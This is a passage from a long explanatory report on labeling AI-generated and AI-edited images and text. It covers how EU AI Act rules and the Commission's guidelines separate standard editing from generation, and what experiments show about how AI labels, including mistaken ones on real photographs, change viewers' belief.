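Wittenberg and colleagues think process labels suit the aim of informing people about origin, while harm labels, or labels that combine both messages, may work better against AI misinformation. The table suggests that the better test for a picture depends on its type. Process tests correctly classify wholly generated pictures, and harm tests are unreliable for them. The reverse is true for real photographs with AI edits, because a process label doesn't distinguish removing a speck from adding a pistol. A platform could therefore label every realistic generated image for its origin, and label an edited photograph only if the edit could mislead. A person or very good software would still have to judge which edits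 could mislead.

### What people take the words to mean

A label also has to use words that viewers understand in the intended way. In 2023 Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand tested nine terms on more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person got one term at random, such as "AI generated", "synthetic" or "edited", read descriptions of 20 kinds of content, and said whether the term applied to each. Eastwood, in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, summarizes the results:

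| Terms | What people connected them with most |
|---|---|
| AI generated, generated with an AI tool, AI manipulated | Content made using AI |
| Deepfake, manipulated | Content that could mislead, with or without AI |
| Edited, synthetic, not real | Neither in particular |

Adding "AI" to "manipulated" moved the term from the misleading group to the AI group. Age, education and familiarity with AI made little difference, but language did. Chinese speakers connected the word for "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese connected it with automation.

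These results support "AI generated" as a process label for wholly generated content. They are less useful for retouched photographs, because people said only whether a term applied, not how much AI work it implied. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes a later experiment on news headlines that addressed this question. Altay and colleagues gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". The definitions ranged from a weak one, in which AI had only improved an article's clarity and style, to a strong one, in which AI had chosen the topic and written everything. People became skeptical of labeled headlines if they got the strong definition or none. The researchers concluded that people assume AI did the whole job unless told otherwise.

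The experiment used text, so extending its result to pictures is an inference, but it fits the complaints. If viewers read labels on pictures the same way, the photographer Matt Suess was right to fear that they would think his sunrise photograph was generated from a prompt.

People also read more into a process label than how the content was made. In the second of two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, people rated "generated using artificial intelligence" 0.21 standard deviations higher than "could mislead people" for helping them understand whether a post was true. In the first, participants rated the AI label as less helpful for this than labels such as "False". Every image in both experiments was AI-generated and misleading, so people were not misled by treating the AI label as a warning, but they would be if it were on a retouched but honest photograph.

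The same researchers tested a softer label, which said that an image was "edited or digitally altered". People found it 0.30 standard deviations less helpful than the AI label for understanding how the image was made. "Edited" alone would probably be too vague for a photograph with an AI-generated sky, and people in Epstein's study didn't connect the word with AI.

There is less evidence on which edits people want to know about. In the focus groups, which met between December 2024 and February 2025, most participants decided that every AI-generated image should have a label, after struggling to say which ones were harmless. One had at first wanted labels for images of politicians and world events but not for pictures of dogs, pies or cars. Participants disagreed about edits. Between two and five thought a label unnecessary for minor AI changes such as filters or background enhancement, because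 people had used filters without labels for years. Between six and nine wanted a label for every AI edit, even a subtle one, because it is hard to say when the meaning has changed. The groups were too small to show what the public as a whole prefers, but they suggest that some viewers would knowingly accept a label on a photograph with only a minor AI edit.

In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), users of an AI editing tool generally described the results as neither entirely their own work nor entirely AI-generated. They cared about whether they could adjust an AI suggestion, reverse it and decide what stayed in the picture. One said that "the AI does not choose the photo or the type of editing". But knowing that the photographer was in control doesn't help a viewer work out whether the passer-by was there.

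Some focus group participants suggested separate wording for partial changes, such as "edited with AI" or "enhanced with AI", though one worried that this would make the system too complicated. Separate wording would at least stop viewers from assuming that a model had made the entire scene.

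## How European law and other rules separate editing from generation

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, uses both process labels and harm labels. Companies that make AI tools must mark the tools' output, however people use it. Professionals who publish output that could deceive people must tell viewers that AI was involved.

### Who has to do what

Article 50 of the Act contains both duties. A tool maker, which the Act calls a provider, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect them as "artificially generated or manipulated". A professional user, or deployer, must visibly disclose any deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, recording or video that closely resembles existing people, things, places or events and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic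 or truthful".

The European Commission interprets this definition in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It takes "authentic" to mean that content is what it purports to be and "truthful" to mean that the content is factually correct. It reads "existing" broadly, so a photorealistic town square that a model invented can be a deepfake if such a square could plausibly exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake. Content can be a deepfake even if its publisher does not intend to deceive anyone.

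If a newspaper uses an AI tool to add a person to a photograph, the tool's maker must put a marker in the file. The newspaper must also add a visible label, because readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software or extra steps. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it too, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. This exemption doesn't cover pictures, so a photo editor's approval doesn't remove the duty to label a deepfake.

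The duty to label leaves out many of the people who post AI pictures. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media is outside the Act, but someone who regularly earns money that way counts as a professional and must label them.

Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under Article 50 either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve markers. Instagram therefore decides for itself whether to label a retouched photograph. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks of deceptive AI content, and the Commission expects markers to help them do so.

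Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that tool makers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The EU published the amending law on 24 July, nine days before the August deadline, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. The extension covered only marking, so professionals had to label deepfakes from August. Nobody has to label content from before 2 August.

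The extension ended the day Instagram tightened its disclosure rules. A company that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as a newsletter noted that day (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities do most of the enforcement.

### When an edit needs no marker

The duty to mark has an exception for uses that a law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Two more exceptions concern editing, and the Commission explains them in points 89 to 92 of its guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

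One exception covers AI that assists with "standard editing". The Commission describes this as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for instance with small changes to grammar, quality or format, and says it "does not involve generating new content". An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

The other exception covers AI that does not substantially alter the material the user supplied or its meaning. The Commission again considers meaning, style and intent, along with format and type of media, and says each case needs its own assessment. The two exceptions overlap so much that the Commission gives a single list of examples for both.

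Under point 92, an exception applies to a particular result, not the whole app. For example, Adobe doesn't have to mark the result when someone uses Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a dust spot, but it does when they use the tool to add a pistol. The share of the picture that AI changed doesn't by itself determine whether the picture counts as synthetic. Content that mixes human and AI work does if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing.

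The phrase "new content" is confusing, because a generative model that removes a dust spot has to generate pixels to replace it. Yet the Commission exempts dust removal, as well as "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation", where software fills in the edges of a picture to fit a different shape. "New content" therefore seems to mean something new in the scene, such as a person or a building. On that reading, most of the retouched photographs that Instagram labeled in 2024 would not have needed a marker under European law.

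The word "style" is harder to reconcile with the examples. Colorizing a black-and-white photograph changes its style in any ordinary sense, yet the Commission lists this edit as exempt. A tool maker can safely follow the list, but the test is less helpful for edits not on it.

Grammar correction and minor polishing of text are exempt if they don't change its substance, meaning or style. Summaries need a marker, as does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. The lightly polished texts that detectors flagged in Saha and Feizi's study, such as the diary-like post with a few added commas, are therefore exempt.

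### What the Commission changed between May and July

The Commission published a draft of the guidelines on 8 May 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). The European Commission took a stricter view of several common edits in that draft than it did in July:

| Edit made with AI | Draft of May 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
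|---|---|---|
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | No marker | No marker |
| Translating a text | Marker | No marker |
| Colorizing a black-and-white picture | Marker | No marker |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Marker | No marker |
| Blurring or pixelating a face | Marker | No marker |
| Removing or adding an object | Marker | Marker if the edit changes the meaning and substance |
| Making extreme color changes | Marker | Marker if they change the meaning, intent and message |
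| Combining several pictures | Marker | Marker if this changes how people, objects, events or facts appear |
| Summarizing a text | Marker | Marker |
| Changing someone's body shape or skin color | Marker | Marker |

The draft's treatment of blurred faces would have produced new misleading markers. If a journalist had used an AI tool to hide a witness's face, the file would have carried the same kind of marker as a fabricated scene. The draft also listed turning a gray sky blue as an edit that needed a marker. The final text drops that example, so a bluer sky in a holiday print probably needs no marker, but the same change in a picture meant to show the weather probably does.

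The May draft was easier to apply, however, because a program can detect that it has deleted an object without understanding the picture. The Commission's July rule requires markers on fewer harmlessly edited photographs, but the software must also judge whether a deletion changed the picture's meaning, and it may not be able to do so.

### Four edits under the final text

The two duties can give different answers for the same edit, as these four cases show.

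| Edit made with AI | Must the tool maker add a marker? | Must a professional publisher add a visible label? |
|---|---|---|
| A spot left by a dirty sensor removed | No | No |
| A product cut out of its background | No | No, unless the result misleads |
| A passer-by removed | Only if this changes the meaning and substance | Rarely, but possibly in a news picture |
| A pistol added to a real photograph of a protest | Yes | Yes |

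The exemption for dust covers spots "caused by a dirty lens or sensor". The speck that PetaPixel removed from its picture of the Galata Tower might have been a mark on the wall, which would make it an object in the scene. The result would probably be the same, since removing one mark from a wall doesn't change what the picture means.

Canva's background remover reportedly triggered Instagram's "AI content" label in September 2026. Two months earlier, the European Commission had put "deleting and obscuring backgrounds" on its list of edits exempt from marking. Canva would therefore not have to mark a plain cutout, even if it used a generative model to make it. The exemption doesn't cover placing the product in a newly generated scene. Even then, the advertiser doesn't have to label the picture as a deepfake if it shows a real product and doesn't mislead people about it. The Commission's example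 is a real car in front of an AI-generated background.

The exemption for backgrounds is probably too generous. Unlike the entry on removing objects, it has no condition about meaning, although a background can give a picture its meaning. Without the background, a soldier photographed at a training ground could appear to be in combat. An authority could still apply the general test of changed meaning, but a tool maker who followed the list would have added no marker.

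Whether removing a passer-by turns a photograph into a deepfake depends on the picture. The Commission lists "removing passerby" among changes to background details that may be too minor to do so, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may be enough. Removing the two parked vehicles from the storefront photograph would require a marker, because their absence was the point of the picture.

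The pistol plainly changes the meaning, so the tool must mark the file. A news site that published the picture would have to label it, but a private person who posted it on Instagram would not. Viewers would then depend on Instagram finding the marker, and under Meta's September 2024 rules the notice would have appeared in a menu.

An edit can also be exempt from the marker and still need a label, because the definition of a deepfake has no exception for standard editing. A 1910 street photograph colorized with AI needs no marker. If a museum sold it as an original color photograph, the image would falsely appear authentic, and the museum might have to disclose the AI edit.

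The Commission lists face replacement among the edits that need a marker, with no exception for minor cases. Read literally, this includes the smiles swapped by Google's Best Take, as Meding and Sorge would presumably want.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

The guidelines explain who must mark or label what, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply, though not conclusive proof.

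Tool makers who sign must generally mark pictures, audio and video in at least two ways, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark, in case one is lost. They don't have to record which part of a picture AI changed or how much of it. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). One permitted method is a shared detector, so that fact-checkers would not have to try each company's tool in turn.

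The experts at first wanted visible labels to separate editing from generation. Their first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, required professionals to sort their deepfakes into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content, such as a picture made from a prompt, contained no authentic human work. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work, and the AI's part affected its meaning, accuracy, emotional tone or another element that could make it falsely appear authentic.

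The examples of AI-assisted content included removing an object, replacing a face, and using a beauty filter that changes someone's apparent age or mood. They also included small edits with large effects, such as noise removal that makes an interview seem to have taken place somewhere else. The Commission's list of edits exempt from markers includes noise reduction, but only if it doesn't change the meaning.

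The final Code of June 2026 dropped the compulsory categories. A signatory's label must show the letters "AI" as its main element. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed. For example, a short note or a pictogram could show that AI altered a face. Viewers must be able to recognize the label without taking any action, so a professional who has to disclose a deepfake could not rely on a notice inside a menu, where Meta put its label for edited pictures.

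The Commission's free icons keep this distinction. The "AI generated" icon is for deepfakes or text that AI produced entirely, and the "AI modified" icon is for human work that AI partly changed. A basic icon shows only "AI", and publishers can add their own wording or a link to further details. They may also design an equivalent label.

The Commission bases its case for adding words on user tests in several EU countries. The tests covered how easily people noticed and understood different designs, whether they trusted the designs, and how authentic they thought the content was. People noticed all the designs easily, but those with a text label such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. In a survey, respondents said explicit wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous.

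These results support separate wording for edited photographs, as some focus-group participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study had suggested. But the results are hard to weigh because the Code leaves out the number of participants and the scores, and the Commission has promised to publish the study behind them but has not yet done so. The Code's summary also doesn't report how the designs affected trust or perceived authenticity, which matter most to a photographer whose real picture is labeled "modified".

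It seems odd to make the clearer wording optional after such a result. One possible reason, according to the law firm Bird & Bird as cited by PPC Land, is that "generated" may imply that a work has no human author. Copyright law doesn't protect such works, so a compulsory choice between the two words could have weakened some publishers' claims to their own pictures. A photographer who edits with AI thus has financial and reputational reasons to prefer "modified".

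### Whether software can apply the test

Tool makers can object that nobody can automate a test that requires case-by-case assessment. An editing app has a record of which pixels it changed and what the user asked for, but not of whether the picture will hang in a living room or support an insurance claim. Human review is not a realistic substitute. If an app handled 10 million AI edits a day, a tenth of them were doubtful, and a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each, the company would need more than 8,300 hours of review a day, or about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts. Those reviewers would still not know what the users planned to do with the pictures.

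The app can sort most edits by type, which weakens the objection. It can detect when a user runs its tool for red-eye, noise, colorizing or background removal, all of which are on the exempt list. Meta already sorts edits this way for advertisements made with its own tools. A general-purpose AI model could probably classify many of the remaining edits by comparing the original with the result. An editing app has both, while a platform usually has only the result. Cases like the passer-by would remain, because the answer there depends on facts that are in neither version.

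For those cases, the cheapest solution is to mark everything. An unmarked fake could cost a company millions of euros, while an unnecessary marker costs it almost nothing. The exceptions release companies from a duty, but they don't forbid markers on exempt edits. Adobe's automatic metadata already comes close to marking everything. Only the requirement that marking systems be reliable might discourage this approach. The Commission explains reliability as accurately distinguishing AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. A photographer could argue that a marker on a dust repair fails that requirement, but it would be difficult to base a complaint on this, since a generative model did make the repair.

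The Act handles the problem better for visible labels, because the publisher decides whether to apply them and knows the caption and the intended audience. In the December draft of the Code, the experts wanted professionals to have people oversee their deepfake labeling rather than rely on automation alone. The final Code is looser and calls for a process, where appropriate, to catch missing and incorrect labels. A newspaper that publishes a few dozen edited pictures a day can manage this.

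Most people who post pictures on social media are not professionals, so the platform decides on the label. The platform doesn't have the original picture or know what the edit was for, and the marker it relies on may come from a company that marks every generative edit as a precaution. Instagram could add the Commission's list to its own exemption for minor edits. This would exempt colorized pictures and plain cutouts when the file shows the kind of edit, but neither C2PA nor the Code requires files to include that much detail.

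## What a label does to belief in the labeled item

If a mistaken AI label makes viewers believe a photograph less, it harms the photographer beyond any loss of reach. To measure this effect directly, researchers have to compare how much people believe something a person made with and without an AI label. Few have done this. Most have labeled content that AI did produce, so their results apply to a retouched photograph only by inference.

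### Human-written headlines labeled as AI

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 participants in total, the first of which directly tested how labels affect belief. In that experiment, run in 2023, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 news stories laid out like Facebook posts, with a headline and a picture but no source. Half of the stories were true. For each story, they saw either the original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Half of the participants rated how accurate the claims were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share the stories, both on scales from 1 to 6.

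One group saw deliberately unreliable labels, with "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on four of the eight human-written headlines and four of the eight from ChatGPT. Participants rated the wrongly labeled headlines 0.12 points lower than the unlabeled human-written ones in the same set. The wrongly labeled headlines also scored 0.18 to 0.20 points lower than human-written headlines in groups where no human-written headline had a label. These figures combine the accuracy and sharing ratings, which fell by similar amounts.

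A drop of 0.18 is equivalent to 18 readers in 100 lowering their rating by one point while the rest kept theirs. Participants rated true headlines about 1.3 points more accurate than false ones, so a wrong AI label removed roughly a seventh of that difference. Marking false headlines as "False" lowered their ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much, so readers did not treat "AI" as another word for "false". But the AI label tended to lower ratings of true headlines more than false ones, while a safeguard against deception should do the reverse.

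When no headlines were labeled, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. Correctly labeling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which canceled nearly all of that advantage. The quality of the writing therefore doesn't explain the drop.

Altay and Gilardi also cite an earlier American experiment in which readers rated human-written headlines as less accurate when the label attributed them to AI instead of a person. Ratings were 1.9 percentage points lower when each reader saw only one kind of label and 3.6 points lower when each saw both. The second condition is closer to a social media feed, where labeled and unlabeled posts appear together.

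### Why a label lowers belief

Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that the label lowers ratings partly because people assume AI did the whole job. In their experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, the label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when participants read no definition of "AI-generated" and by 0.08 when they read that AI had done everything. It had no detectable effect when they read that AI had only polished the text.

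This suggests that viewers who knew AI had removed only a speck from a photograph might not trust the picture any less. But the researchers gave participants the definition before showing them any headlines, quizzed them on it and then repeated it. On Instagram, hardly anyone opens the explanation behind the label.

Under other explanations, better wording would help less. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 total participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved. If people object to the use of AI itself, the label "edited with AI" may bother them too, although perhaps less than "AI-generated".

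*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile reduced their trust in it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Because the label was wrong, this experiment also directly tests the effect of a false positive. Social media feeds again resemble the setting in which the wrong label reduced trust.

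### Accuracy ratings and opinions

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 test of an AI label on 3,861 British adults. The participants came from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses, so they represented the public better than the paid volunteers in most such experiments. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a proposal to pay every person a regular sum, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report.

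People who saw the label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a 5-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. But they supported the policy as much as people who didn't see the label, and they were no more worried about misinformation in general.

The label had a weaker effect when people first read a short, neutral text about what generative AI is and how news media use it. By the researchers' estimates, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the text and 0.08 with it. They had expected the text to strengthen the effect. They suggest that it made AI seem more normal, so the label was less surprising.

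If so, the loss may have shrunk since 2024 as people have become used to AI. It could also have grown, because people who have since been fooled by several fake videos might take a label as a stronger warning. Altay and Gilardi considered both outcomes possible. Most of the experiments on text date from 2023 or 2024, so they can't show which has happened.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether a label stops an argument from changing people's minds. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message written by the AI model GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support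 for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase with the AI label differed from the increase with no label by only 0.11 points, and the margin of error ruled out a loss of more than about 1.7 points. In the AI-label group, 94.6 percent of people believed the label about who wrote the message, so disbelief in the label doesn't explain the result. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

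Labels did not change support for the policies in either the British or the American experiment. The experiments differ on perceived accuracy, which their designs may partly explain. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, a more flattering label than any Instagram uses. In the group without a label, 31 percent of people already thought AI had written the message, which would reduce the difference between the groups. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect a difference of three points out of 100, so they could have missed a small loss in perceived accuracy.

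The lack of an effect on persuasion gives photojournalists little reassurance. Readers can judge an argument on its merits without trusting its author, but they can't check a news photograph that way. The photograph is useful as evidence only if they accept that the scene happened, which is closer to a judgment about accuracy than about persuasiveness.

### An experiment in which labels helped false posts

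Lin and Zhang reported in the *Journal of Science Communication* in March 2026 that labels made correct information less credible and false information more credible. In their experiment, 433 people read eight Chinese posts in the style of the social network Weibo, on topics such as food washing and heart health. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, half from accurate material and half from rumors that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

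Participants rated credibility on a 5-point scale. The notice lowered the ratings of correct posts by 0.21 points and, based on Lin and Zhang's coefficients, raised the ratings of false posts by about 0.7 points. People with negative attitudes toward AI marked the correct posts down more than others did.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which made the false claims more believable, but also think of AI as cold, which made them value the explanations in the correct posts less. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favorably than people in the West, which might explain why Western researchers have not found the same pattern.

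The notice may instead have made people less sure. The researchers had picked correct posts that scored above 3.5 points in a trial run and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice pushed every rating toward the middle of the scale, correct posts would lose credibility and false ones would gain it. Separating these explanations would require repeating the experiment with more convincing false posts. The experiment used only eight posts, none written by humans, so the result is a reason for concern about labels on science posts but doesn't establish an effect.

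The experiments used different scales, so this table converts the changes to a share of each scale's full range:

| Experiment | Labeled text | What people rated | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Human-written headlines, wrongly labeled | Accuracy or willingness to share | 2% to 4% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | Accuracy | 4% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | Support for the policy | No significant change |
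| Gallegos and colleagues | AI-written arguments | Support for the policy | No significant change |
| Lin and Zhang | Correct AI-written posts | Credibility | 5% lower |
| Lin and Zhang | False AI-written posts | Credibility | About 18% higher |

The drops in accuracy and credibility ratings are similar even though the studies differ in country, wording and kind of text. A true text's rating seems to drop by a few percent of the scale when it gets an AI label, and Altay and Gilardi's comparison suggests that the drop is about as large when the label is wrong. However, Li and Yang reported in 2024 that an AI label had no significant effect on either AI-generated or human-written content, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts (2026)*.

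### Real photographs with a false label

The results for text may not apply to pictures. A label on an article is about who wrote the claim, while a label on a news photograph is about the evidence for it. Viewers might therefore react more strongly to a label on a photograph, or less strongly if they see the picture as only an illustration.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in April 2025, in a survey that followed their focus groups. They showed 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union 24 posts in the style of social media news. Half of the posts had real photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half of the claims in each set were true. Participants said whether they believed each claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. The third group saw the label on a third of the real photographs and on only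 two thirds of the AI images.

For true claims with real photographs, belief was lower in the group that saw labels with errors than in the group that saw correct labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers thought they might have had too few cases to detect a loss of belief. This is the best available test of the false positives that photographers complain about.

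The analysis also made a loss of belief hard to detect, because it combined posts with and without false labels. Each participant in the group with errors saw six true claims with real photographs, and the researchers compared the results for all six, although only two of the photographs had a false label. If a false label reduced the share of people who believed a claim by 6 percentage points, the average for the six posts would fall by only 2 points. The survey therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but the effect could still be as large as those found for headlines.

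The evidence is clearer for AI images. When an AI-generated image accompanied a true claim, such as that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*, labeling the image made people less likely to believe the claim. Labels also helped people reject false claims slightly more often. Participants correctly rejected 84.9 percent of false claims with labeled AI images and 82.1 percent of those with unlabeled ones. Overall, the labels did not improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The researchers concluded that participants were treating the label as a sign that the claim was false instead of examining the claim.

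Viewers are also bad at noticing wrong labels. Among people who had seen only correct labels, 48.9 percent thought that some real photographs had been labeled by mistake, compared with 52.8 percent of those who had seen such mistakes. Other pictures of a famous event may make false positives easy to spot, as some focus group participants had expected, but few people will look for a second photograph of a local fire.

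Brain recordings also provide direct evidence. Mitrevska and colleagues describe work by Eiserbeck and others, who showed people real photographs of faces and told them that some were AI-generated. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, most of the usual early emotional response disappeared, and later brain activity associated with evaluation increased. The belief did not change their responses to angry faces.

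Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with no label or with the label "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Wrong labels strengthened a brain signal that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees, but did not change the signal for emotional engagement.

These two results bear on whether viewers can correct for a wrong label, though neither establishes that anyone found a photograph less believable, and 30 people is a small sample. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that people can set a label aside if it affects only the judgment they report, but if it changes how they see the face, they won't notice the influence and can't correct for it.

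### Believing that a real news photo is AI

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, measured behavior as well as belief. They had 2,870 British adults read an article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, about protests in California. Some saw the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit. Others saw a close copy made with DALL·E, with or without a caption saying it was AI-generated. Participants then chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter.

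Sign-ups barely differed, ranging from 36.5 to 39.3 percent across the four groups. Afterward the researchers asked whether the image was AI-generated, and the answers were close to guesses:

| Image shown | Said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% |

People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and had a lower opinion of the site, even when the photograph was real. Among people who shared the same belief, it made no difference whether they had seen the real photograph or the copy.

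None of the real photographs in this experiment had an AI label, so the researchers did not test false positives. The link to false positives is an inference that a wrong label makes some viewers believe a real picture is AI-generated, and that this belief makes them think less of whoever published it.

The second step is uncertain because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already disliked the site would be less likely to want its newsletter and perhaps more likely to say that its picture was fake. The researchers had assigned the captions at random, however, so they estimated the effect of belief only from the change in belief that the captions caused. Estimated this way, believing the image was AI-generated still lowered people's opinion of the site. The estimate for newsletter sign-ups was also negative, but too imprecise to rely on. The method assumes that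 captions affect opinions only through beliefs about the image, which is doubtful because a professional photo credit might by itself make a site look more reliable.

A label can only affect people who notice it. The caption raised the share of people who recognized the AI image from 45.8 to 51.6 percent, an increase of about 6 people in every 100. Even if each of those people became 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, the average would fall by only 0.6 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only changes larger than about 5.5 points. The lack of an average effect therefore doesn't show that the label is harmless to people who notice it.

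How noticeable a label is also helps explain why the results vary so much. Before people read the message, Gallegos and colleagues told them who had written it, and nearly everyone remembered. Lin and Zhang used a red notice above the text. Adena and colleagues used small print under a picture, as news sites do. An AI label on a photograph in a fast-moving feed probably gets less attention than any of these, which would make the average loss of belief smaller than in most experiments.

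Readers who notice the label may apply it to the accompanying article as well as the picture. One of Adena and colleagues' participants wrote about the caption, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." A false label on a real photograph could therefore reduce the credibility of a newspaper's unlabeled reporting.

### Wording and design

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs against having no label in an experiment with 911 people. The designs differed in tone, color and icon, position, and amount of detail. Labels made people more likely to believe that a post was AI-generated or AI-edited, and how much they trusted the label depended on its design. Labels did not change whether people said they would like, comment on or share the post.

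When people trust a label's design, correct labels are more useful and wrong ones more harmful. Gamage and colleagues measured what people believed about where the content came from, so it is unclear from their results whether people also doubted what the content showed.

More detailed labels don't clearly change how people react either. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions (2025)*, people found detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the images no more or less. The subject of the image mattered more, and people trusted and engaged with low-stakes images more than high-stakes ones. *Drowning in AI Slop (2026)* reviews other research that found labels reduce engagement, so it is still unclear whether they do.

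For *AI-Generated or AI-Modified?* (2025), Jung, Hua and colleagues asked 14 people in focus groups how they understood labels on social media posts. Some assumed that labeled content was fake, while others thought it looked trendy or like an advertisement. The participants preferred labels added by creators to labels added by the platform. Viewers might therefore think better of a photographer who accepts a false label to restore a post's reach than of one whose label Instagram imposed.

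No published experiment appears to have compared how "AI-generated" and "AI-edited" labels affect belief in the same real photograph. Altay and Gilardi's definitions come closest, but they concerned headlines. Wittenberg and colleagues tested "edited or digitally altered" only on misleading AI images, and the European Commission has not reported how the word "modified" affected trust.

A researcher could test this by using AI to remove a speck of dust from a real news photograph, then showing it to participants either without a label or labeled "AI-generated", "edited with AI", or "edited with AI to remove dust". Participants would say whether they believed the scene had happened. The experiment would also need a second photograph, to which AI had added a pistol, shown with the same general labels. If "edited with AI" kept people from doubting the first photograph, it might also keep them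 from doubting the one with the pistol.

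## What a label does to belief in everything left unlabeled

People who know that a platform labels AI images may assume that a picture without a label is a real photograph. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised an early version of this worry, asking whether labeling some media would falsely imply that nobody had manipulated the rest. The Oversight Board had a similar concern when it advised Meta not to label photographs yet.

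In what researchers call the implied truth effect, people believe unmarked false claims more when other false claims carry warnings. The implied authenticity effect concerns where content came from, and occurs when unlabeled images seem more real because others have AI labels.

### Warnings on some headlines make others more believable

The idea that labels affect belief in unlabeled content comes from research on fact-checking. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching warnings to news stories that fact-checkers disputed. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how such warnings affect belief in stories without them.

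A 2017 experiment showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the average rating of false headlines without a warning from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These changes are small, probably because many people overlooked the warning, but the increases were about a third as large as the drop.

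This can happen even with careful readers. If a headline has no warning, either nobody has checked it or fact-checkers found nothing wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a reader who thinks fact-checkers may have cleared the headline should believe it a little more. The more headlines the reader thinks fact-checkers have examined, the larger the increase should be.

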